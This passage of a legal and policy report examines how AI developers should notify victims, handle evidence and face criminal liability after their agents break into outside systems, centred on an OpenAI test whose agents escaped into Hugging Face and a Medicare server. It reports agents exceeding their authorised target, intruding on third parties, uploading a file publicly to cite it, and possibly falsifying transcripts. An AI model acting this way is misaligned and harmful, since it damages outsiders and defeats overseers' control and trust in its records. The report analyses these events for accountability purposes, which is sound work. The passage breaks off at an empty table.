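The cases in which somebody else was harmed are therefore the ones with no deadline. Delaying publication is sound because an early announcement could lead attackers to an open weakness. Security researchers similarly give a software maker time, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it, but they start counting from the day they tell the maker privately. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the agency on day 83.

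The framework would be better with separate deadlines for telling the affected organisation and telling the public. Twelve business days from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Even twelve business days is more time than a company needs to send a warning of a few sentences.

The framework also depends on OpenAI recognising that an outsider was affected, which it may not be able to tell from its own logs. OpenAI said it stayed silent about the German wiki because the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Several of the six published reports describe smaller cases of the same difficulty. In one, from October 2025, a model that could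 not find the information it needed uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite the file as a source. The model did not break into any system, but the hosting service might have wanted to know about the upload.

The Business Times also notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had disclosed them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. A voluntary framework cannot prevent that by itself, because the company decides which incidents go on each track. The framework does commit OpenAI to a process that outsiders can use to judge its conduct, and the company had no such commitment in August. OpenAI describes the framework as a first step and plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

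### What a usable notice contains

An organisation that receives a notice has to confirm that the notice is genuine, stop any continuing access, and find out what it has lost. Each item in the table helps with one of these tasks.

| Item | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| A named person with a direct phone number, and a deputy for other time zones | Ask questions immediately |
| A way to verify the sender, such as a number on the developer's own website | Rule out a hoax |
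| Start and end times, with the time zone | Find the activity in its own logs, and save them before they expire |
| Network addresses and machines the agent used, including any it had taken over | Search for other visits and block them |
| Accounts, passwords and tokens the agent used or saw | Replace them and check whether anyone else has used them |
| Files and data the agent read, copied, changed or created | Decide whether it must notify its own customers or a regulator |
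| The weakness, and whether it is still open | Close it |
| An offer of the raw logs | Check the developer's account independently |

A notice is much easier to believe if it includes a detail that only the intruder could know. In the Medicare case, the test file that the agent left on the server would have been such a detail. With the file's exact name, location and creation time, staff could have looked for it before testing anything. The credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared in July served the same purpose.

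The developer should choose the channel as carefully as the wording. It can use a public security mailbox, but it should also telephone, ask for the person on duty, and keep trying other contacts until somebody confirms reading the message. If the recipient is a government body or runs an essential service, the developer should copy in the national cybersecurity agency. An intruder may still be reading the recipient's email, so the developer should send technical details of any unfixed weakness by an encrypted route agreed by phone.

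Before the developer shares raw logs with an affected organisation, it has to remove other parties' data, because an agent that entered several organisations' systems may have left all their passwords in one transcript. The developer should keep the untouched original and tell the recipient what it removed. This work can take days, and the first notice shouldn't wait for it.

Using facts that have since become public, OpenAI could have opened its email to Services Australia like this:

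> Between about 4 and 5 am AEST on 19 June, an AI model that OpenAI was training broke into your Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The model used a weakness that lets an outsider run commands on the server without a password, and we believe the weakness is still open. It read internal files and created at least one file. We have not finished checking whether it copied credentials, so we recommend treating every credential on the server as exposed.

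A developer can send this version without knowing why the model did it. It also contains no admission of fault, which is usually what a company's lawyers worry about when they ask to review a notice. The developer can agree the wording of such a template with its lawyers before any incident, so that only the facts need checking when one happens.

The developer should also state in the notice when it expects to write again and whether it plans to publish. Ministers' staff in Canberra spent part of September guessing at OpenAI's plans. If OpenAI had proposed a publication date, the two sides could have agreed on one, and the agency would have had a deadline for fixing the weakness before it became public.

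## Giving findings to criminal investigators

Once the affected organisation knows what happened, the developer has to decide whether to give its evidence to criminal investigators too. In the United States it can usually choose, because federal law imposes no general duty to report a crime, even on a company with clear evidence of one. But a company that stays silent must not hide the crime, destroy the records or lie to federal officials who ask about it.

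### When silence becomes a crime

The main limit on silence is the offence of misprision of felony. Under 18 U.S.C. § 4 (*Misprision of felony*, 2020), anyone who knows of a federal felony, conceals it and does not report it as soon as possible can be imprisoned for up to three years. The Ninth Circuit's *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, explains that failing to report is not a crime by itself, and that the prosecution must also prove an act intended to conceal the felony. A developer that finds an intrusion in its logs and does nothing therefore doesn't commit misprision, but it might if it edited the logs or gave the affected organisation a false explanation.

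Courts elsewhere have been less definite. The First Circuit, which covers Puerto Rico and most of New England, considered the case of a police officer who gave the Drug Enforcement Administration an accurate anonymous tip and then refused to say more. Prosecutors treated the refusal as concealment, and the officer pleaded guilty. On appeal, he argued that the law requires an act of concealment. The court called the argument serious but let the conviction stand. The case is a weak precedent against a company because he was involved in the crime and had a police officer's duty to report it. Still, telling investigators only part of what it knows may not protect a developer.

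Misprision also requires that somebody has committed a federal felony. The CFAA punishes intentional access, and a model is not a legal person, so if no human intended the break-in, there may be no felony to conceal. A developer can't safely rely on this while the cause is uncertain, because the same logs may turn out to be evidence of a break-in by an outsider or an employee.

Two other criminal statutes apply regardless of what caused the intrusion. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, a person who knowingly makes a materially false statement to federal officials faces up to five years in prison, even if they were not under oath. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, a person who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started, faces up to 20 years. Routine deletion is lawful, but a developer that lets its usual 30-day deletion run on logs it knows the FBI will want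 risks being accused of obstruction.

A few states go further than federal law. Ohio makes it an offence to knowingly fail to report a felony, and its statute separately mentions unauthorised access to computers. California's SB 53 requires a warning within 24 hours when a critical safety incident endangers someone's life.

### The Uber security chief's conviction

Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating an earlier breach at the company. He presented Uber's security programme to FTC staff and testified about how it encrypted data. In October 2016 hackers got in by much the same route as in the earlier breach, using login keys they found in Uber's code on GitHub, and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

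Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and a group of colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewarded outsiders for finding security flaws, and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded anything. Sullivan then approved further statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said the hackers had taken no data. The chief executive found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

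Prosecutors charged Sullivan with obstructing the FTC's investigation, under 18 U.S.C. § 1505, and with misprision for concealing the hackers' felony. A jury convicted him of both, and the trial judge gave him three years' probation. A unanimous Ninth Circuit panel upheld the convictions in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November (Judge McKeown, *USA v. Sullivan*, 2025). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

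Sullivan had argued that he personally had no duty to give the FTC information. The appeals court did not decide whether that would have been a defence, because everyone accepted that Uber had such a duty, and the jury must have found that Sullivan wilfully caused Uber to break it. A developer that is already answering a federal agency's questions therefore has much less freedom to stay silent about a new incident than one that no agency has questioned. An employee who wilfully causes the company to withhold information can also be convicted, even if only the company had a duty to disclose it.

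Sullivan also argued that the agreement had made the hack lawful retroactively. McKeown rejected this because liability under the CFAA depends on whether a person had permission at the time of access. If companies could grant permission afterwards, she reasoned, hackers could demand it as part of a ransom, and companies could withdraw permission from honest researchers after they had finished. An AI developer might be tempted to make a milder version of Uber's agreement, in which the affected organisation accepts help with repairs and both sides call the intrusion a security test. Such a deal can settle the organisation's own claims, but it can't authorise the access retroactively.

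Sullivan's convictions rested on more than silence, although security chiefs could read the opinion as a warning to report everything because it ends by stressing "the importance of transparency even in failure situations". He misdescribed the hack, approved false statements and hid it from an agency that was investigating the same subject. A developer that keeps its records and misleads nobody is in a very different position, even if it never reports the incident to the FBI.

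### What OpenAI and the FBI have said

An OpenAI spokesperson said in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face breach and had been transparent with them about its findings, according to Business Standard. An unnamed person said OpenAI had been in touch with the US government since learning of the breach. Hugging Face declined to comment. Combs (2026) reported on 23 July, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI also declined to comment.

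The spokesperson's statement doesn't identify the agencies, the date of first contact or the records OpenAI supplied, or say whether the company supplied them voluntarily or in response to a demand. The FBI's refusal to comment doesn't clarify any of this, because the bureau rarely confirms or denies that an investigation exists.

"Transparent" is also hard to judge from a statement made in the first days. OpenAI was still securing the models involved, and the finding that about 700 agents had joined the attack came a month later. Whatever it told investigators in July was probably incomplete, though not because of bad faith, and the public doesn't know whether it later sent them a correction.

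Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September and requested documents by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model from the outside assessment. The assessment also did not determine when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, which is one of the facts a criminal investigator would most want to know.

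### Customers' data and the developer's own

Whether a developer may volunteer information to investigators depends mostly on whose information it is. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, bars companies that carry or store the public's communications from giving the contents of a customer's messages to anyone unless an exception applies. They also need an exception to give a customer's account details to a US government agency. Investigators can obtain the contents with a warrant, and a subpoena is enough for basic details such as a name or a means of payment.

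The law is unsettled on how far the act covers conversations with a chatbot. Congress wrote the act for email providers and for companies that store or process other people's data, and an AI service looks most like the second group. But the act protects contents held by a storage or processing company only if the company isn't authorised to use them for anything other than storage or processing, and some AI companies' terms let them train models on conversations. Customers can sue a provider that wrongly discloses their data, so a developer is safer assuming that the act applies.

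An emergency exception lets a provider disclose contents and account details to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. That would cover a customer using a model to shut down a hospital's network, but not one stealing source code. Another exception lets a provider disclose information to protect its own rights or property, which helps when a customer attacks the developer itself but is hard to apply to an attack on someone else.

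In most cases of customer misuse, then, the developer has to wait for a warrant. Until one arrives, it can describe the attack without identifying the customer, say that it holds relevant records, and preserve them. Investigators can require it to preserve the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. The delay is frustrating when only the developer knows who the offender is, but it allows a judge to review a private company's suspicion before investigators see a customer's private messages.

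The act does not stop a developer from sharing records of an internal test, because no customer typed the prompts and the transcripts are the developer's own business records. The act would have allowed OpenAI to give the FBI all its ExploitGym transcripts on 20 July without a warrant.

The transcripts may still contain other people's information, such as passwords and private files that agents copied. The developer may also have signed a confidentiality contract with a testing firm or cloud supplier that allows disclosure only when the law requires it. Lawyers sometimes solve this with a "friendly subpoena", a legal demand that the company has asked to receive for records it is willing to hand over.

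| Material | May the developer volunteer it to US investigators? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, logs and transcripts from an internal test | Usually | Other people's data, and promises of confidentiality |
| A customer's conversations with a model | Only under an exception, such as an emergency or the customer's consent | Otherwise investigators need a warrant |
| A customer's name and payment details | Only under an exception | Otherwise investigators need at least a subpoena |
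| Network addresses, attack methods and software flaws | Usually, with extra protection under the 2015 act | Personal information unrelated to the attack |
| A lawyer's analysis, or a forensic report written for one | Yes | Usually loses privilege against everyone else |
| Model weights | Usually, if they are the developer's own | Theft, and seldom any need |

### The 2015 information-sharing act

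The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often confused with the federal agency CISA because they have the same initials, encourages companies to share cyber threat indicators (technical details needed to identify or describe an attack) and defensive measures with one another and with the government. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the act's main protections: shared information is exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests, companies' liability for sharing it is limited, and sharing does not waive legal privilege.

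A stopgap funding law keeps the act in force until 11 December 2026. The act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed briefly that autumn and again early in 2026. Congress made the February renewal retroactive, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), but companies that shared information during a gap could not have known it would. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December as the expiry date.

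*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants changes that address free speech. A developer that intends to rely on the act after 11 December has to check whether Congress has extended it. Under the act's terms, information shared before it expires stays protected afterwards.

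The act doesn't require a human attacker. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. An agent's intrusion can fit that definition. The network addresses OpenAI's agents used, the flaw in the package server and a description of the stolen data would probably count as indicators. Wiley Rein points out that the act applies despite any other law. A developer may therefore be able to share a network address from a customer's account, even though the Stored Communications Act would normally prevent it.

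An indicator has to be information that is necessary to describe or identify a threat, and the rest of a developer's account doesn't fit this definition well. Defenders don't need to know why the model attacked, how the company had trained it or who decided to let the test continue, though a prosecutor would care about these facts most. A developer that sends investigators a 40-page report should not expect the act to protect the whole report because one page lists some network addresses.

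The act's protections have other limits. The liability protection mostly applies to indicators sent through the Department of Homeland Security's system, so a company that gives them directly to an FBI agent keeps the protection for privilege but may lose the protection against lawsuits. The liability protection covers claims about sharing, such as a customer's complaint that the developer disclosed an address, but not claims about the intrusion. The government may also use indicators to prosecute hacking offences, and the act makes no exception for the company that supplied them. Before sharing, the company must remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

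### Privilege over forensic reports

Legal privilege in the United States takes two forms. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects litigation. After a breach, companies often have their outside lawyers hire the forensic firm, hoping that one or both protections will cover its report. Two courts have rejected such claims when the lawyer's involvement changed little.

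When Capital One discovered a breach in 2019, the bank already had a contract with the forensic firm Mandiant. Its lawyers then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services. The bank initially paid from a budget it had labelled business-critical, and it gave Mandiant's report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because Mandiant would have written much the same report without any lawsuit.

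The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument in Washington in 2021, after hackers took information about a Chinese dissident it represented. The firm claimed to have run two investigations, an ordinary one by its usual security company and a privileged one by Duff & Phelps. The judge found little sign that the ordinary investigation had produced findings of its own. The Duff & Phelps report was the firm's only real account of what had happened, and the firm had shared it with its managers, its IT staff and the FBI. The judge treated this wide sharing as evidence that the report served ordinary business purposes.

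Even a privileged report usually loses its protection when the company gives it to the government. Companies have asked courts to accept "selective waiver", which would let them show a document to prosecutors and still withhold it from everyone else. Nearly every federal appeals court that has considered the idea has rejected it; the Eighth Circuit is the exception. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), a lawyer gave federal prosecutors copies of his stolen documents so that they could investigate the theft. The prosecutors promised to keep the copies confidential except where the law required disclosure. The Ninth Circuit held that he could no longer withhold the documents from his opponents in a separate lawsuit, even though he was the victim of the suspected crime.

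Courts reason that privilege exists so that clients will speak openly to their lawyers, and that a client who shows those communications to a third party has shown that secrecy was not essential. This reasoning is coherent, but it penalises companies for helping investigators. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, however, a company that deliberately gives a federal agency one privileged document has to surrender others on the same subject only if fairness requires a court to consider the documents together.

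Many companies respond by running two investigations, one to establish and record facts that they expect outsiders to read, and another to advise lawyers on what the company may be liable for. In 2015, a court in Minnesota let the retailer Target withhold most of the material from its legal investigation because a separate team had done the ordinary investigation for the payment card companies. The facts themselves are never privileged. An agent's commands were in the logs before any lawyer was involved, so the developer can give those logs to the FBI without disclosing its lawyers' work.

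This arrangement reduces candour. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people who work on breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. They found that lawyers often told forensic firms not to make recommendations or write down their findings, and kept the conclusions from the security staff who had to fix the problem.

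The effect could be worse after an AI incident. Engineers' guesses about why a model attacked somebody are also safety research that other teams need to see before the next training run. If the engineers share those guesses only on calls with a lawyer, investigators will get an accurate list of commands but no explanation. A developer that expects to publish a technical report, as OpenAI did, would do better to put the technical explanation in the factual investigation and accept that its opponents will read it. The legal investigation can then cover only legal questions.

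### A handover in order

The developer first has to choose an agency. If the affected organisation has already reported the intrusion, it is simplest to ask for its contact and join that case, so that two teams don't investigate the same attacker separately. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI contacted it, and could have made the introduction on 20 July. Otherwise, a US developer would normally go to the cyber squad at its local FBI field office. Meeting the squad before an incident is worthwhile, because investigators may take some time to believe a stranger who reports that software carried out an intrusion.

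Next, the developer needs to establish its status in the investigation. The Justice Department distinguishes a witness from a "subject", whose conduct falls within the scope of an investigation, and a "target", whom prosecutors have substantial evidence against and expect to charge. A developer is a victim and a witness if an outsider got in with its stolen password, but it should assume that it is at least a subject if its own model may have carried out the attack. OpenAI was arguably both a victim and a subject. The developer's lawyer can ask the prosecutor about its status, but the answer may change with the evidence and binds only the office that gives it. *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026), for instance, reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over possible breaches of state consumer protection law.

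The company should tell employees that its lawyer represents the company, not them. An engineer who approved continuing a test may have different interests from the company and may want separate legal advice before an interview. A company that fears prosecution can ask prosecutors for a written agreement limiting how they may use what it tells them. These agreements usually still let prosecutors follow up leads from that information, so a company should not treat one as immunity.

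The first substantive document should then set out the facts: which systems the agent entered, when, with which credentials, and under what prompt. Conclusions about motive or fault can follow in a separate document, with the probabilities and confidence levels that any early report needs. The factual account has to include embarrassing facts. If OpenAI's chronology had begun on 9 July, it might have been accurate throughout, but investigators would have missed the alarm of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue.

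The developer should supply original records, or exact copies, along with its summary and the digital fingerprints and custody record it made when it preserved them. Investigators also need the network logs, since an agent may have falsified its own transcript. US evidence rules allow a qualified person to certify electronic records in writing, including copies matched by fingerprint, so an engineer may not have to appear at trial just to confirm that the files are genuine. The developer should decide early who will sign the certificate, and choose someone who understands the logging system and had no part in running the test.

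Some material is too dangerous to copy freely. Working attack code for an unpatched flaw can do the same damage from an investigator's laptop as from an agent's sandbox, and stolen credentials may still work. The developer should encrypt both, list them separately and explain the danger on the first page, where investigators will see it. Until the vendor fixes a flaw, a description of it is enough for most purposes.

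Investigators will seldom need the model's weights. Anyone who stole a complete copy could run the model without safeguards, and police evidence systems are not designed to protect files that foreign intelligence services want. The developer can instead let investigators direct tests on its premises while someone they trust watches and records the results. METR and Redwood learned a good deal on site at OpenAI but were kept from questioning the research model, a restriction that a criminal investigator should not accept.

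The developer can't guarantee that any of this will stay with the investigators. If prosecutors charge a customer, they have to give the defence any evidence that helps its case, and the customer may well argue that the model chose the attack. A defence expert would then have good reason to test the model. The developer can ask the judge for a protective order restricting who sees sensitive material and where, and its request will be stronger if it marked the material as sensitive from the start.

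Errors need correcting in writing, even when someone has already mentioned them on the phone. Part of the case against Sullivan was that he left old statements to the FTC uncorrected after he knew that the breach had exposed unencrypted data. In an invented case, a good correction might be:

> On 5 March we told you that the agent had read no credentials. That was wrong. On 12 March we searched a second set of logs and found that it had read three. We attach the logs and have told the hosting company which credentials to replace.

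Sending several correction letters might make a company look careless, and its lawyers may worry about that. But investigators are used to facts changing, and a dated correction is good evidence that the original mistake was honest.

### Evidence across borders

An agent can enter a foreign server as easily as a domestic one, but police generally can't seize records in another country without its consent. They traditionally request such records through a mutual legal assistance treaty. If Australian police wanted OpenAI's records of the Medicare intrusion, their government could ask the US Justice Department, which would obtain them through an American court. This often takes months. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States, Australia and most European countries have joined, lets one country ask another to preserve data while the formal request goes through.

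There are faster routes, but they were built to obtain user data, and it is not clear that a developer's notes on its own experiment count. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let police in one country send orders directly to communications providers in the other. The agreements bar British and Australian police from targeting people in the United States. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

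Voluntary disclosure is therefore often the quickest way for a foreign investigator to get the records of an internal test. OpenAI could send its own transcripts to the Australian Federal Police immediately, subject to the same checks on other people's data as when it shares them with US law enforcement. Customer data is harder to share because the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act refers to government agencies, which the act defines as American ones. A US developer that wants to warn foreign police by sharing the contents of a customer's messages should therefore involve the FBI or get legal advice on another route.

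The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe, and an order from a foreign court is not by itself enough to justify one. An affected organisation in Germany that wanted to help the FBI might find it easier to give its logs to the German police, who can pass them on under a treaty. If the organisation has already sent those logs to the American developer, the developer should tell the organisation before giving them to anyone else.

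Privilege also varies by country. Some European countries protect conversations with a company's in-house lawyers less than American courts do, so a memo that is privileged in San Francisco may not be privileged in the company's Brussels office. A developer dealing with police in several countries should keep one index of what it sent to whom, and send every correction to all of them. Investigators share information with each other, and if two agencies have different versions of the same chronology, they will ask which one the company believes is correct.

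## When the developer is itself under investigation

When Hugging Face went to law enforcement in July, investigators had to find out who had broken in. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own model was responsible. No court can convict a model, so the people left to investigate are those who trained it, launched the test and read the alarms, and the logs that clear an outside hacker also become evidence about the developer.

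So far, state attorneys general have pursued OpenAI harder in public than federal prosecutors have, relying on consumer protection law. The wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) explains much of this.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

The CFAA contains several offences, each defined by a different combination of conduct and state of mind. The table lists those most likely to arise when an AI agent enters a third party's systems. It gives the maximum sentence for a person's first offence, excluding cases of injury or death.

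| Offence under § 1030 | Access | What else must happen | Longest sentence | What is missing if nobody told the model to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional, without authorisation | The person obtains information | 1 year, or 5 with an aggravating factor such as financial gain | Intent to access |
| (a)(3) | Intentional, without authorisation, to a non-public US government computer | Nothing more | 1 year | Intent to access |
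| (a)(4) | Knowing, without authorisation, with intent to defraud | The access furthers the fraud and yields something of value | 5 years | Intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Not required; the person knowingly sends a program, code or command | The person intentionally causes damage | 10 years | Intent to damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional, without authorisation | The person recklessly causes damage | 5 years | Intent to access |
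| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional, without authorisation | The access causes damage and loss | 1 year | Intent to access |

A prosecutor would have little trouble proving several elements of the offence in the Hugging Face case. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet is a "protected computer". The act defines a person to include companies, so prosecutors can charge a company, though a court can only fine it. Hugging Face had not authorised the access, and the agents took information.

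Damage is harder to show because the act defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Many courts have held that copying data without changing it is not damage, so the theft of four code repositories might not count, but altering a file would. Loss is easier to prove because it includes what the victim spends on investigation and repairs.

The main obstacle is intent. When Congress added the word "intentionally" to the act in 1986, a Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access. Nobody has produced evidence that a person at OpenAI wanted agents inside Hugging Face's systems.

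According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, prosecutors have to show that the person knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Johnson attributes this requirement to the law itself, but it is a charging policy in the Justice Manual, the Justice Department's internal rules. The department can change it without Congress, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. While the policy stands, what OpenAI learned on 20 July cannot meet this requirement for the access of 11–13 July.

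Under the policy, prosecutors should also not charge good-faith security research. A developer would have a weak claim to this exemption for a capability test, because it covers people who look for flaws in a system in a way designed to avoid harm, and OpenAI was not testing Hugging Face's defences. The developer's better argument is that it never intended the access.

### Whether recklessness is enough

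A law firm's article on Mondaq (2026) argues that the CFAA already contains a recklessness standard, in § 1030(a)(5)(B). It suggests that a company could be liable under that provision if it deliberately disables a model's safeguards while leaving the model some connection to the internet.

The article quotes the provision accurately, but the quotation doesn't support the conclusion. The offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". The access must be intentional, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. Someone who deliberately breaks into a server and recklessly crashes it fits the offence, but the provision does not cover a company that recklessly lets an agent escape without intending it to enter anyone's server.

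Mondaq cites two cases in support. In United States v. Morris (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. He had not meant to cause damage, and the program multiplied faster than he expected, but he had written it to enter computers he had no right to use. In Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a court let a car owner's claim proceed after a remote software update caused unintended damage, but the manufacturer had intended to access the cars. Both cases help a prosecutor when somebody intended the access, but the prosecutor must still prove that intent.

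The same difficulty affects private lawsuits under § 1030(g), which Mondaq describes as a possible route for claims based on recklessness or foreseeability. Under that section, someone harmed by a violation of the act can sue, but they must still prove the violation, including intent. The section also bars claims for negligent software design. A company in Hugging Face's position would probably do better with an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

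A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if staff knew about an intrusion while it was happening. Suppose an alarm at 10 a.m. shows an agent inside a hospital supplier's server, and an engineer lets the run continue until noon because the data is interesting. For those two hours, the company knows the access is unauthorised and can stop it, but chooses to keep the agent running. Its lawyers could still argue that failing to stop an agent is different from accessing a computer, but a jury might not be persuaded.

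According to the public record, OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents were using the package server to get into the wider network. That is very different from knowing that agents were inside another company's systems. The agents' use of exposed Hugging Face tokens in May would matter more if someone at OpenAI knew of it by July.

### Five lawyers on the chances of a charge

Former prosecutors and other lawyers disagree about this, but less than their quotations suggest. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section and helped write its policy on security research, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Kiran Raj, another former department official, told the Los Angeles Times that it would be a big stretch to say the companies were trying to hack anyone. He added that even if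 an agent did something intentionally, its intent would be hard to attribute to the company.

Michael Zweiback, who led the cyber section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, was more open to the idea of a case. He said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that had been reckless in testing its agents. If an agent got loose and caused substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. The article doesn't tie his remark to a particular offence, and under the CFAA his argument has the same problem as the one on Mondaq. He may be right that prosecutors would look, but a judge might not let the charge reach a jury.

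Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company this happened to could say it had no idea its model would act like that. This is persuasive as a point about foreseeability, because no frontier developer can plausibly call such an escape unimaginable after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. But the charging policy requires something close to knowledge that an agent is in a particular stranger's server, which is more than knowing that agents sometimes break out. Kajunju's argument would therefore support a negligence claim better than an indictment.

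The most quoted remark came from Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He proposed replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the OpenAI incident. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm is right about how the incident would read if an employee had carried it out. A company is criminally liable for what its employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, sometimes even when they break its rules. If an employee had noted that the test authorised only the target server and then attacked Hugging Face anyway, as one agent did, the company might have been liable despite its instructions. But the comparison adds a person whose intent the law can attribute to the company, which the actual case lacks. Ohm seems to accept this.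 In *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report on the hearing, 葉 (2026) reports him as saying that agents' conduct is hard to pursue under present law, especially where no human intended the crime. His comparison is therefore better understood as an argument for changing the statute.

### What the FBI and the Justice Department have said

At a congressional hearing in September, FBI Director Kash Patel called autonomous attacks "the new frontier". When Senator Josh Hawley asked what the bureau would do about them, Patel talked about resources. He said the FBI needed to go after people who create models in order to commit crimes, and should not punish those who lawfully create something that a criminal then takes and changes. Neither description fits the OpenAI incident in July, in which a lawful developer's own model attacked somebody with no criminal involved. Patel's answer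 suggests that the FBI would give such cases low priority, but he did not rule out pursuing them.

Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke more broadly and vaguely, saying that the department had no plans to regulate AI but that "if anyone associated with AI violates ..." He did not say whether a developer in OpenAI's position has violated criminal law, which is the disputed point. When the Los Angeles Times published both statements, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation of any of the companies.

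President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. According to Mondaq, the order covers employing AI agents to take data that someone then uses unlawfully. That is aimed at people who direct agents. An executive order can change which cases prosecutors prioritise, but it can't change what they have to prove.

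A developer shouldn't treat any of these statements as a promise. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so they could bring them over the July intrusion until July 2031, and by then other people will be running the department. The developer therefore has good reason to keep the records at least until that date.

### Bills that would change the test

Two senators want to remove the obstacle of intent. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two new kinds of liability:

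- An operator would be liable under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

A company testing its own model would be both operator and developer. The rule for developers would reach much further than present law, because it would not require anyone to intend any access. A company that runs hacking tests knows that its agent can hack, so a case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Skipping the tests would not help, since the company would probably still have had reason to know that its agent could hack. Murphy says that executives could go to prison, which is an unusual penalty for failing to realise something.

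The operator's part is odder because, in MeriTalk's summary, the agent itself acts recklessly, and a court would struggle to decide whether software had consciously disregarded a risk. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley had earlier written of companies that design agents recklessly and users who deploy them recklessly, a version courts could apply much more easily.

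Accounts of the enforcement powers differ too. 葉 reports that federal and state attorneys general could prosecute offenders, while MeriTalk describes a power to sue to stop them. MeriTalk's version is more likely to be right about the states, because they do not normally prosecute federal crimes.

The bill is not law, and the politics are difficult. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) points out that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that he opposes exempting AI laboratories from liability, but that does not mean he supports new liability. Even if the bill passed, its new crimes would not apply to the intrusions of 2026, because the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

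Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. An organisation whose systems an agent has entered might benefit more from being able to sue than from a prosecution, because a fine normally goes to the government.

### From a preservation letter to a lawsuit

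While federal prosecutors said little in public, other officials had begun asking for records.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What OpenAI received | Did it have to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
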